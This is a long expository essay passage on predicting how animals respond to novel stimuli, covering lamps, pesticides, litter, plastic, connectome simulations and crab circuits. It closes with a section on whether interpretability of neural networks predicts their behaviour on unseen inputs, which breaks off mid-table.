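Even with an accurate count of lost eggs, we couldn't predict what would happen to a population. If half the females near a stream laid their eggs on panels, the next generation of adults might be half as large, or it might be as large as before if the stream has food for only a small fraction of the larvae that normally hatch. The effect also depends on how many insects come near a panel, which an experiment beside a swarm can't measure.

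In *Solar panels can attract breeding water insects* (2010), its announcement of the 2010 study, Michigan State University warned that local populations could collapse. Six years later, Száz and colleagues wrote that there was still no empirical evidence that polarized light or any kind of ecological trap had caused a wild population to decline. *Solar photovoltaic energy development and biodiversity conservation* (Gómez-Catasús, Morales and colleagues, 2024) likewise described information on the effects of solar power as "scarce and scattered". To test the warning, researchers would have to count the insects emerging from streams for several years before and after panels go up nearby, and compare them with insects from similar streams without panels.

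## Which responses surprised researchers, and what had they missed?

The mayflies that preferred matte glass surprised researchers who knew how mayflies find water but not everything that makes one surface more attractive than another. Other surprises had different causes, and preventing them would have taken different remedies. If biologists believe in the wrong mechanism, they need an experiment in which the right one would lead to different behaviour. If they have missed part of the mechanism, they have to look for it elsewhere in the body. If nobody has thought of the new option, somebody has to consider it before even perfect knowledge of the animal can help predict the response.

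### Insects at lamps

*Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues, 2024) dates the earliest written records of light traps to the Roman Empire around 1 AD. Since then, people have been able to predict that moths would gather at a new lamp without knowing the mechanism. But biologists were probably wrong about why insects gather at lights, and so about what they do when they get close.

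Researchers had several explanations for why insects gather around lamps. Insects might fly towards light to escape, as they would towards a gap in the leaves. The lamp's heat might attract them, or its glare might blind eyes adapted to the dark. Perhaps the best-known explanation was that insects steer by the moon and mistake the lamp for it.

The moon theory leads to an exact prediction about the insect's path. The moon is so far away that an insect which keeps it at a fixed angle $\alpha$ to its direction of flight travels in a straight line. Near a lamp, the same rule produces a curve. Let $r$ be the distance to the lamp, $\theta$ the angle the insect has travelled around it, and $v$ the insect's speed. The insect approaches the lamp at a speed of $v\cos\alpha$ and moves around it at $v\sin\alpha$, so

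$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} = -r\cot\alpha, \quad\text{which gives}\quad r = r_0\, e^{-\theta\cot\alpha}.$$

An insect that keeps the lamp at 80 degrees to its heading flies in a logarithmic spiral and finishes each circuit about a third as far from the lamp as it started. It flies in a circle only if it keeps the lamp at exactly 90 degrees.

For a long time nobody could check this properly, because small, fast animals are hard to track in three dimensions in dim light. One earlier team attached moths to polystyrene boats. Fabian and colleagues used pairs of high-speed cameras and infrared light to make 477 recordings in Costa Rica, mostly of wild insects around lamps. In a laboratory, they also glued tiny reflective markers to moths and dragonflies to measure how each insect tilted its body in flight.

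The insects mostly flew at right angles to the lamp and rarely headed straight for it. Many circled it steadily. Others climbed steeply away from it until they lost all their speed, and some that flew over it turned upside down and dived into the ground.

The dorsal light response, a reflex biologists already knew about, can explain all three patterns. It makes most flying insects keep their backs towards the brightest part of their surroundings. That is normally the sky, even at night, so the reflex usually keeps an insect the right way up, but near a lamp it tilts the insect over. An insect's wings push it in a roughly fixed direction relative to its body, upwards and forwards, so when it leans towards a lamp at its side, its lift pulls it round the lamp. The insect tips backwards and climbs if the lamp is behind it, and flips over if the lamp is below.

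The markers confirmed that the insects tilted their backs towards the lamp. On a scale from −1 (back tilted directly away from the lamp) to 1 (directly towards it), two kinds of dragonfly and two kinds of moth averaged between 0.79 and 0.84. One of the dragonflies, the common darter, scored only 0.17 in the dark. Yellow underwing moths typically leaned 14 degrees to one side under a diffuse overhead light but 48 degrees near a lamp.

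Fabian and colleagues also tested the reflex against the moon theory by switching off one lamp and switching on another while wild insects were circling. An insect using the light as a compass should keep it on the same side of its body. Of the 37 insects that began to circle the second lamp, 25 changed direction, which put the light on their other side. In computer simulations, the tilt alone kept most insects near a lamp, while insects without it flew away. The heat theory was already doubtful because LEDs give off almost no infrared radiation and still trap many insects.

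If the reflex is responsible, a bright artificial light should be harmless when it resembles the sky. To test this expectation, Fabian and colleagues pointed a shielded ultraviolet lamp up at a white sheet stretched overhead. Insects flew along beneath the sheet without gathering at the lamp. Their paths were typically 1.2 times as long as the straight line between start and finish, compared with 3.2 times around a bare lamp. When the lamp shone down on a sheet on the ground, insects tumbled and crashed. Fabian and colleagues published the expectation together with the result, so it isn't strictly a forecast. It was still risky, because insects that simply flew towards light should have flown up to the overhead sheet.

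It is harder to say whether biologists could have foreseen the circling. They had documented the reflex well in tethered insects and could have asked how it would affect an insect near a lamp. But they also had good evidence that some insects navigate by the sky, so existing research supported a prediction of spirals about as well as one of circles.

The reflex still doesn't predict how every insect will respond to light. Three oleander hawkmoths flew over lamps in 71 recorded flights without flipping or circling, and vinegar flies were also unaffected. Lamps outdoors do trap oleander hawkmoths, so perhaps the moth's state or the lamp's wavelength matters. Other flies crashed when ultraviolet light came from below but not when white light did. Fabian and colleagues also can't explain why insects don't tilt towards the moon when it is low.

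The researchers did not test what brings insects to a lamp from far away. In the one long-distance tracking experiment they know of, only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a lamp ended their flight there. Lamps may therefore mostly trap insects that were passing anyway.

Having the wrong mechanism did little to impair predictions of whether moths would gather at a lamp, but it matters more when choosing a remedy. Sensor weighting, which adds up how strongly a lamp stimulates an animal's eye, can give the same total for light from a sheet overhead and light from a sheet on the ground. Yet insects fly normally under the overhead light and crash when the light comes from the ground. Fabian and colleagues recommend using fewer unshielded lamps that point upwards and reducing the light reflected from the ground.

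### Bees that prefer pesticide

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that spread through a treated plant and into its nectar and pollen. In insects, they imitate acetylcholine, a chemical that nerve cells use to send signals. Low doses can impair a bee's learning and foraging, so one might expect bees to avoid contaminated nectar. Some people had suggested that bees could reduce their exposure by feeding on other flowers.

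In 2015 Sébastien Kessler and colleagues gave individual honeybees and buff-tailed bumblebees three tubes for 24 hours: one with water, one with sugar solution, and one with sugar solution and a neonicotinoid pesticide (design described in Muth, Gaxiola and Leonard, 2020, *No evidence for neonicotinoid preferences in the bumblebee Bombus impatiens*). At concentrations found in nectar, the bees avoided none of the three pesticides tested, and they ate more of the sugar solution if it contained imidacloprid or thiamethoxam. Yet when Kessler's team recorded from taste neurons in the bees' mouthparts, the pesticides neither triggered a response nor weakened the response to sugar.

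A forecaster who reasoned from what selection favoured would have expected bees to avoid a poison. With only the recordings, a forecaster would have expected them to treat the two sugar solutions alike, which is better because it correctly rules out avoidance, but still misses their preference for the poisoned solution. Something that happens after swallowing must have changed what the bees ate, as with the mice that learned to prefer sugar through a sensor in the gut.

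Kessler warns in *A dangerous habit* that planting wildflowers at the edges of fields may not be enough to protect bees, because the bees may not choose the clean nectar.

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking Honeybee Preference for Neonicotinoids by Interfering With Dopamine Signaling*, looked for the missing explanation in the brain. They reasoned that neonicotinoids might make food more rewarding because they act on the same type of receptor as nicotine, which triggers dopamine release. In one experiment, they gave caged honeybees five feeders, three of which contained the neonicotinoid thiamethoxam, for ten days. From the first day, the bees ate more from those three than from the other two, and they ate more from feeders with more thiamethoxam.

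A device that recorded individual bees showed that they visited clean and contaminated food about equally often but spent longer feeding on the contaminated food. We would expect this if bees couldn't tell the two apart until they had eaten some. Bees had higher brain dopamine than other bees while feeding on thiamethoxam, but the difference was gone ten minutes later.

Li and colleagues then tried to block the preference with fluphenazine, which blocks dopamine receptors. They put it on the bees' backs because it tastes bitter and the bees might have refused food that contained it. Bees that had lived on thiamethoxam were more likely than others to stick out their tongues when a sugar-free thiamethoxam solution touched their antennae, and fluphenazine greatly reduced this response.

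That last result is puzzling, because bees that cannot smell or taste thiamethoxam shouldn't respond to it. Perhaps feeding on it had made them more likely to respond to any drop of liquid. Li and colleagues describe the link with dopamine as correlative, partly because dopamine also affects how bees move and learn. The five-feeder experiment used only three cages. It also kept each solution in the same place for all ten days, so the bees could have favoured a position.

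Not all bees show the preference. Muth and colleagues offered individual common eastern bumblebees imidacloprid in twelve combinations of pesticide and sugar concentration. Over 24 hours the bees showed no overall preference, and when there was no sugar, they drank slightly less of the water with pesticide than of plain water. In a second experiment, bees did not return more often to artificial flowers whose colour, scent or position had accompanied the pesticide.

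Length of exposure may explain some of the disagreement. In *Foraging bumblebees acquire a preference for neonicotinoid-treated food with prolonged exposure*, Arce and colleagues let colonies of buff-tailed bumblebees choose among feeders for ten days. After the first day the bees showed no preference for the stronger pesticide solution and ate less of the weaker one, but their consumption of both then rose faster than their consumption of clean food. This doesn't explain why Kessler's bumblebees preferred the pesticide within a day. The experiments also differ in species, pesticide and how the bees were kept.

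The forecast that bees won't avoid the pesticides has held up better. Earlier studies disagreed about whether bees can taste neonicotinoids, so *Mouthparts of the bumblebee (Bombus terrestris) exhibit poor acuity* tested concentrations spanning six orders of magnitude. Bumblebees did not avoid even lethal doses, and their taste neurons' firing changed only at extremely high concentrations, and then only slightly.

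Before 2015, a forecaster could have used the published facts to argue either that bees would prefer neonicotinoids or that they would not. The comparison with nicotine supported a preference, but there was also evidence that neonicotinoids make bees eat less.

### Beetles and beer bottles

In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were short, brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base. To test whether the bottles attracted the beetles, Gwynne and Rentz put four on open ground, and within half an hour males had found two of them. The males stayed until somebody removed them, even though ants were attacking one of the beetles.

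Biologists had known for decades that male insects will court crude imitations of females, so the beetles' behaviour was consistent with existing knowledge. But biologists had no reason to wonder how a beetle would respond to a bottle. Similarly, the aliens in the ice cream argument have no reason to wonder how humans would respond to ice cream.

A biologist could confidently predict that some insect will try to mate with some piece of litter, but would have almost no chance of naming the insect and the object, because there are so many possible pairs. Suppose 10,000 species of insect each come across 1,000 kinds of manufactured object. If only one in 100,000 of those 10 million pairs leads to a mating attempt, there are still 100 cases that someone could discover.

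A forecaster given the bottle could have predicted better by comparing its colour, gloss and texture with those of a female, but only if someone already knew which of these features the male uses. Much of the evidence that texture matters came later, from the bottles.

Companies could screen some products this way before selling them, as towns can with lamps. Screening makes most sense where an object is common, its appearance is easy to measure, and biologists know what the local animals look for, though few people in 1983 would have thought to check how beetles respond to beer bottles.

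### Seabirds and the smell of plastic

Many seabirds eat plastic. *Threat of plastic pollution to seabirds is global, pervasive, and increasing* (2015) reports that researchers had found it in 80 of the 135 species covered by studies published between 1962 and 2012. The usual assumption was that birds eat it because it looks like food.

Savoca, Wohlfeil and colleagues (2016), in *Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical for olfactory foraging seabirds*, proposed that smell also leads seabirds to eat plastic. The sea gives off dimethyl sulfide where small animals graze on plankton, and some petrels and related birds use this smell to find food. They showed that small pieces of plastic that had spent time in the sea also gave off dimethyl sulfide, because of the organisms growing on them. Among petrels, albatrosses and their relatives, they found that species that respond to dimethyl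 sulfide eat plastic more often.

The chemistry is an experimental result that even critics accept as important. The link between smell and diet is a correlation across species that depends on which species count as responsive. In *Comment on "Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical"*, Dell'Ariccia, Phillips and colleagues (2017) object that Savoca and colleagues classed three species as responsive although tests had shown they were not. Savoca and colleagues had also classed nine untested species as responsive or unresponsive.

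This objection is partly right, because classifying untested species is a serious fault in a small comparison. But for two of the three "unresponsive" species, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues quote an abstract that describes responses to dimethyl sulfide as "much less robust" than responses to other smells, which means a weak response rather than none.

To include more species, Savoca and colleagues also used nesting habits as a stand-in for smell, because birds that nest in burrows tend to respond to dimethyl sulfide. They left out diving petrels, which nest in burrows but do not respond to it. Dell’Ariccia and colleagues point out that nearly all the surface-nesting species are albatrosses or close relatives of the fulmar. Comparing species by nest type therefore amounts to comparing branches of the family tree, which differ in size, diet and anatomy as well as in their use of smell.

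Anatomy matters because researchers usually count the plastic in a bird's stomach, not the pieces it swallows. If a bird swallows $r$ pieces a month and keeps each for $T$ months, its stomach will hold about

$$N = rT$$

pieces. A bird that swallows one piece a month and keeps it for six months has six pieces in its stomach. A bird that swallows three a month and gets rid of them within a month has only three. Anyone who judged by stomach contents would conclude that the first bird eats more plastic, when it eats a third as much.

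The strongest evidence against the smell account comes from prions, a group of small petrels. Among birds from the same region and period, thin-billed prions were the most likely to contain plastic, at 69%, although a test of their chicks found no response to dimethyl sulfide. The figure was 59% for the Antarctic prion, the only prion that has been shown to respond. It was lowest, at 30%, for the species that relies most on filtering its food from the water. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues conclude that prions pick out plastic mainly by sight. They also note that currents collect plastic and plankton in the same places, so a bird could follow a smell to a feeding area and then eat plastic because it looks like food.

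*Anosmia impairs homing orientation but not foraging behaviour* offers some evidence that smell plays a limited role. Free-ranging shearwaters that had lost their sense of smell had trouble finding their way home but still found food. They may have remembered where to look or followed other birds, and the experiment was too short to show whether they could have kept finding food for a whole season.

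Savoca (2018), in *The ecology of an olfactory trap*, again argued that chemical cues lead marine animals to eat plastic, and other researchers still cite this explanation. *Alterations in characteristics of plastic ingestion and decreasing body condition*, a study of short-tailed shearwaters, says that dimethyl sulfide probably causes some birds to mistake plastic for food. However, the short-tailed shearwater is one of the three species that Dell’Ariccia and colleagues say do not respond to dimethyl sulfide.

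Other knowledge about the birds predicts moderately well how much debris they eat. The best model in *Ecological drivers of marine debris ingestion in Procellariiform Seabirds*, based on a bird's taxonomic group, diet, feeding method and exposure to debris, accounted for about half of the variation in how many pieces birds had eaten. Fairy prions, which pick food from the surface, contained about four times as many pieces as fluttering shearwaters, which dive for similar food in an overlapping area.

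A direct test would offer wild birds identical-looking pieces of plastic, some scented with dimethyl sulfide. If the smell triggers eating, birds should swallow more of the scented pieces. If it only draws birds to an area, the scented pieces should attract more birds, but once there, the birds should be equally likely to eat either kind.

What people should do partly depends on which explanation is right. Savoca and colleagues recommended making plastics that marine organisms are less likely to grow on. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues replied that chemicals used for this can poison other sea life, and that keeping plastic out of the sea would be better. Their objection applies even if smell does attract the birds.

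### Hindsight and missing cases

Counting the successes and surprises in the cases people have collected would not give a reliable estimate of how often biologists can predict responses to new things.

A response looks more predictable once it is known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. People he told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than people he told nothing, even when what he told them was false. Being told an outcome also changed which facts in the description they judged relevant. In further experiments, people who knew an outcome overestimated how likely they would have thought it without that knowledge, and how likely others had thought it.

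Hindsight can also bias anyone who judges whether the insects' circling was foreseeable. Someone who knows about the tilt will notice the old experiments on tethered insects and pass over the old work on the moon. Trying to be fair is not a reliable remedy, because Fischhoff's readers were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them. It would be better to describe the animal's mechanism and the new object to biologists who don't know the result, and ask them to predict the response.

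The other problem is that many responses are never reported. Ignoring a new thing may well be the most common response to it, but it is also the least likely to be published. Few people would write a paper about a beetle that walked past a beer bottle, because it would be less entertaining than one about a beetle on the bottle.

A made-up example shows how much this can distort a success rate. Suppose animals meet 1,000 new things and are attracted to 50 of them. A forecaster predicts attraction in 200 cases, including 40 of those 50.

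| | Attracted | Not attracted |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: attraction | 40 | 160 |
| Forecast: no attraction | 10 | 790 |

If journals publish only the 50 cases of attraction, the forecaster seems to have been right 80% of the time, even though only 20% of the predicted attractions happened. Selective reporting can also make forecasters look worse than they are, because unexpected responses are more interesting than expected ones, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

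A fair count would have to start with a list of new options drawn up by someone who did not know how animals respond to them. The list could pair every insecticide approved in a given year with each common pollinator in the region. Forecasters would then write down a prediction for every pair, including those where they expect no response. They would also have to say when each prediction applies, since a bumblebee may respond to a pesticide differently on the first day than on the tenth.

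Observers would need to watch every pair equally carefully, report the pairs in which nothing happened, and include enough animals to tell a weak response from none. Some forecasters should work only from records of how animals have treated similar things, so that we can measure what knowledge of the mechanism adds. Correct predictions about closely related species should not count as fully separate successes, because the species may respond alike just because they inherited the same mechanism.

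*Anthropogenic Debris Ingestion by Avifauna in Eastern Australia* compared the debris inside birds with 396 pieces collected in 90 trawls at sea. Soft plastic was the most common type in the trawls, at 41%, but hard plastic made up 64% of what the marine birds had eaten. The trawls sampled what birds could have eaten, including pieces they left alone, which stomach contents can't show. But the comparison doesn't prove that birds prefer hard plastic, because hard pieces may stay in the stomach longer. Settling that would require watching what the birds swallow.

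## Would a complete map of the nervous system be enough?

Many of the surprises so far came from gaps in what biologists knew. They had studied the mouse's tongue but not its gut, or how moths navigate but not how a reflex would affect them near a lamp. If such gaps were the only problem, someone who knew every part of an animal's nervous system could predict its response to anything. Biologists can now begin to test this idea, because they have a map of the neurons in a fruit fly's brain and the connections between them, called a connectome.

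### Simulating a fly's brain

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a simulation of 127,400 neurons. When a simulated neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses (points of contact) between them. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the receiving neuron fires too. Otherwise, the voltage drifts back to its resting level. All the neurons have the same settings, and Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

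To imitate the taste of sugar, the researchers made the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire and checked whether the activity reached a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, the activity reached the motor neuron in every run. After the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it did so in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

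Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the simulation's predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct. This figure somewhat overstates how well the simulation predicts behavior. Many of the predictions came from a test of 106 types of neuron, which the researchers activated with light in genetically modified flies. The simulation predicted that 11 types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did, as did 4 of the other 95. A prediction that none of the 106 types would do so would have been right 87% of the time, but would have missed all 14 that did, 10 of which the simulation identified. On the predictions outside this test, the simulation's accuracy was 84%.

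Some of the predictions were about results biologists already had, but others contradicted what they expected. Earlier work suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The simulation predicted that these neurons would instead make a fly less likely to extend its proboscis to sugar, unless the sugar was very concentrated. Experiments confirmed both predictions. In another case, two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Based on these counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate it. The simulation correctly predicted that only the first would do so strongly, apparently because the second also activates neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron.

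The simulation did worst with neurons that inhibit others or release slow-acting chemical signals. For example, activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend their proboscis, possibly by silencing a neuron that was suppressing the response. In the simulation, every neuron is silent until something activates it, so Phantom has nothing to silence.

Predicting how flies would respond to a new sweetener poses a more basic problem, because the simulation starts with taste neurons that are already firing, and the wiring doesn't show which substances make them fire. For the same reason, chemists in 1878 could not have used a complete map of the human brain to predict that saccharin would taste sweet.

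### Showing mice new patterns

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained without any wiring data could predict neural responses to new kinds of stimuli. They recorded about 66,000 neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice watching more than 900 minutes of natural video, and trained an artificial neural network to predict the activity. They then froze the network's core and fitted the rest to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of video for each. They tested it on stimuli absent from training, including still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving dots and patterned noise.

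The researchers scored the model by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, scaled so that a perfect model would score 1 despite noise in the recordings. For the striped patches, the median score passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of video from a new mouse. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of video to do as well. A score of 0.55 means the model accounts for roughly 30% (0.55 squared) of the predictable variation in a typical neuron's activity. The model did better at predicting which patterns individual neurons respond to most strongly. For the 11% of neurons most sensitive to a pattern's orientation, its estimate of the angle that produces the strongest response was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one.

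So a model can predict responses to new kinds of stimulus even if nobody understands how. However, stripes and moving dots consist of edges and movements that natural videos also contain, so they are less novel than they look. The model also covers only parts of the visual system, in mice that were watching passively. It predicts activity in the cortex, so a forecaster would still have to work out what the mouse will do.

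### Crab circuits that fail in different ways

Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University studies a much smaller system, a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach of the Jonah crab. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. Biologists know the circuit's cells and connections well. Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015) report in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* that the rhythm speeds up as the water warms, but each group keeps its place in the cycle. At extreme temperatures the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes".

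Circuits that behave alike in ordinary conditions can fail in different ways. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) isolated the neurons that set the pace of the rhythm and warmed them from 7°C to 31°C. Above 23°C, some sped up, some slowed down and many stopped.

Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, changed the acidity around 15 stomach circuits and 15 circuits that drive the heart. Both rhythms generally continued from pH 6.1 to 8.8, a range in which the concentration of hydrogen ions varies about 500-fold. At pH 5.5, 14 of the 15 stomach circuits stopped firing, but only 6 of the 15 heart circuits became less regular. Strongly alkaline conditions disrupted the heart circuits more than the stomach circuits. The two circuits use almost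 the same ion channel genes, so a list of parts would not have predicted this difference.

Haley and colleagues think individual crabs differ because they produce the same rhythm with different mixtures of ion channels, the pores that let electric current into and out of a neuron. They call this almost certain, although they didn't measure the channels in the crabs they tested.

Computer models show that the explanation is possible. Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, built 36 models of the stomach circuit with the same connections but different channel strengths and temperature sensitivities. They selected models that kept a normal rhythm from 10°C to 25°C. Above 25°C, some fell silent and others fired irregularly. In one model, removing a potassium current disrupted the rhythm badly at 10°C but had little effect at 25°C. In another, removing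 a different potassium current only slowed the rhythm at 10°C but silenced the circuit at 25°C.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a rhythm continues as long as the combined strength of two kinds of channel, A and B, is between 2 and 22. Warming doesn't affect channel A, but the strength of channel B doubles with every 10°C. If a crab has $a$ units of A and $b$ units of B at 10°C, the total at temperature $T$ is

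$$a + b \cdot 2^{(T-10)/10}.$$

Crab 1 has 9 units of A and 1 of B, and crab 2 has 5 of each.

| | 10°C | 20°C | 30°C | 10°C, A blocked | 30°C, A blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crab 1 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 1 (fails) | 4 |
| Crab 2 | 10 | 15 | 25 (fails) | 5 | 20 |
| Average of the two | 10 | 13 | 19 | 3 | 12 |

At 10°C only the total matters, so any mixture that adds up to 10 produces the same rhythm. Both crabs also keep their rhythm at 20°C, and they have the same wiring diagram. They respond differently only when something affects the two channels unequally. Heat stops the rhythm in crab 2, and a drug that blocks channel A stops it in crab 1, but only in the cold. Averaging measurements from many crabs would make the forecast worse, because a crab with average channel values keeps its rhythm in every condition in the table.

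A biologist who knew how much of each channel a particular crab had could easily calculate how its rhythm would fail, so in that sense the problem is still incomplete knowledge. But Alonso and Marder's models have 31 channel and synapse strengths and 24 temperature sensitivities, and many combinations produce a similar rhythm, so the biologist can't work out these values from the rhythm alone. Measuring them directly is also hard, because isolating one current in a living neuron usually means blocking the others, which changes the activity the biologist wants to explain.

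A complete list of strengths might still not be enough, because the response can depend on what has just happened. In one of the models, a neuron stopped firing as it warmed and started again only after cooling to about 2°C below the temperature at which it had stopped. Between those two temperatures, the neuron can be either active or silent, depending on whether it had been cooler or warmer before. *Repeated applications of high potassium elicit long-term changes in a motor circuit* suggests that real neurons also retain effects of earlier experience, since exposing crab neurons to high potassium appears to change the balance of their channels, with no visible effect until the next exposure.

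These results apply most directly to heatwaves, drugs and pesticides, which alter how neurons work. They are weaker evidence about how animals respond to new sights and tastes. A street lamp, for example, does not change a turtle hatchling's ion channels, and hatchlings with different channels may well respond to it in the same way.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the cells (Patrick Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The cells' properties may matter more than the strengths of the synapses. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, found that models of the crab's stomach circuit are disrupted less by changes in synapses than by changes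 in the neurons' own ion channels.

Researchers can try to fill these gaps by training a network that has the animal's wiring, but several solutions may fit. *FlyHack* (2026) examined such a network, based on the fly's visual system, and found that the circuit that seemed to produce a given result differed between trained versions. Recordings from a small share of the real neurons can sometimes show which solution is right, according to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*.

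Neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that travel beyond the synapse. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for decades. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated its neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The results differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of signals sent outside the synapses. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of one large class of these signals.

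A map of the nervous system also leaves out the body, including the sensors in a mouse's gut and the wings that pull a moth around a lamp. Researchers can attach a simulated brain to a simulated body, but lifelike movement is then poor evidence that the simulated brain is accurate. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company Eon Systems announced it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of it controlling a virtual fly. Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues posted a study that connected a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly's body. They trained an extra network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. Shiu, who now works at Eon, agreed that its fly was not a full copy. His earlier feeding study is more convincing because it used no extra network and the response almost always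 disappeared when he and his colleagues shuffled the connections.

A connectome also records one animal at one moment, and experience changes connections. The connection strengths in the feeding simulation are fixed, so the simulated fly cannot learn from what it eats. A similar simulation of a mouse would miss the preference for sugar over sweetener that develops with experience. A forecaster would need to know how experience changes the brain to predict that preference.

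### Simulating an animal and understanding it

Biologists may eventually supply many of these missing pieces. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) propose that understanding a circuit should mean being able to simulate its activity, predict the effects of damaging or altering it, and generate realistic artificial wiring diagrams. They argue that brains may be too complicated for people to reduce to a simple explanation. An advantage of their definition is that anyone can test whether a model meets it, but a model that does might not help anyone decide which new options to worry about.

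A faithful simulation of a male jewel beetle would reveal his attraction to beer bottles only if somebody thought to add a bottle to it. Someone who understood which features attract him could go through a list of common products and pick out those that might do the same, including some that nobody had associated with beetles.

A fast simulation can partly make up for a lack of understanding. Wang and colleagues point out that their model allows almost unlimited experiments, so researchers could run a similar model of a beetle on a million images to see which ones attract it. They would still have to choose the images. If they instead had a computer generate images and keep the most attractive, it would probably produce extreme patterns very unlike the images used to check the model, and the model's predictions are least reliable for such patterns.

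Understanding can also lead to wrong predictions. In the fly's grooming circuit, a person who knew that 78 synapses led directly to the grooming neuron would probably have predicted wrongly, while the simulation took the inhibitory neurons into account. But nothing in the simulation's output showed that its prediction about Phantom was wrong. Shiu and colleagues could explain that error, and say which other circuits the simulation would probably get wrong, because they understood what they had left out of it.

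## Can reading a neural network's internals predict its behaviour on unseen inputs?

A map of a fly's brain leaves gaps, but researchers studying an artificial neural network can read every connection strength, record every unit and rerun the network as often as they like. They can't try every input, though, so they too have to predict how it will respond to new ones. They call inputs similar to the training data in-distribution, and inputs that differ from it in a relevant way out-of-distribution.

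An early success came in 2019 from the activation atlas, a map of what the units in an image classifier respond to. The map showed that features resembling a baseball's stitching counted towards the label "great white shark". When researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier labelled the photograph "great white shark".

### Attention heads and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state at that point in the text, and updates the list layer by layer. Attention heads carry information between tokens. For each token, a head gives that token and every earlier one a weight, then mixes in information from each in proportion to its weight. The weights add up to 1. If one token gets most of the weight, researchers say the head attends to it.

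A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read something from a network's internal state, such as whether a statement is true. A probe that works shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the internal state or disable part of the network (ablation) and see whether the output changes. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that probes could easily read many quantities from a language model's internal state that had no effect on its output. Another quantity that probes could read, a measure of surprise, did affect the output.

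### Brackets that fit two rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Victoria Li and colleagues trained 270 small networks to label strings of brackets true or false. They chose the training strings so that two rules gave the same labels. The equal-count rule labels a string true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nested rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one.

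The string `())(` has two opening and two closing brackets, so it is true under the equal-count rule. The nested rule can be checked by reading from left to right, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The running total is 1, 0, −1, 0. It falls below zero at the third bracket, which closes nothing, so the string is false under the nested rule.

| String | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | Used in training? |
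|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Yes |
| `((()` | False | False | Yes |
| `())(` | True | False | No |
| `))((` | True | False | No |

Every network learned to label at least 99% of strings of the familiar kind correctly, but these results did not show which rule each network followed. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. Sixty-six networks followed the equal-count rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nested rule at least 90% of the time. Many of the others fell in between.

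Li and colleagues wanted to predict these results from the attention heads, using only familiar strings. The network gives its answer at a marker at the end of each string, so they looked at how each head spread its attention from that marker over the brackets. Some heads separated the brackets where the running total was below zero from the rest. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of bracket.

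There were two main types of attention head. In the string `())(((`, the running total is below zero only at the third bracket, and a violation-detecting head attends mostly to that bracket. A sign-matching head attends to brackets where the total is on the same side of zero as it is at the last bracket. Here the total ends at 2, so the head attends to every bracket except the third.

Such a head was a good sign that a network would follow the nested rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the unfamiliar strings by the nested rule. The sign was less good at finding every such network, because 32% of the networks that mostly followed the nested rule had no hierarchical head. (None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nested rule.)

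### Internals compared with training records

A forecaster could also predict the rule from how a network was trained, without examining its heads. The main influences on the rule were the number of layers and the weight decay, a setting that pushes connection strengths towards zero during training. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on networks they had not used to build the predictors. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen network that follows the nested rule above one that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

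| Basis of the prediction | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
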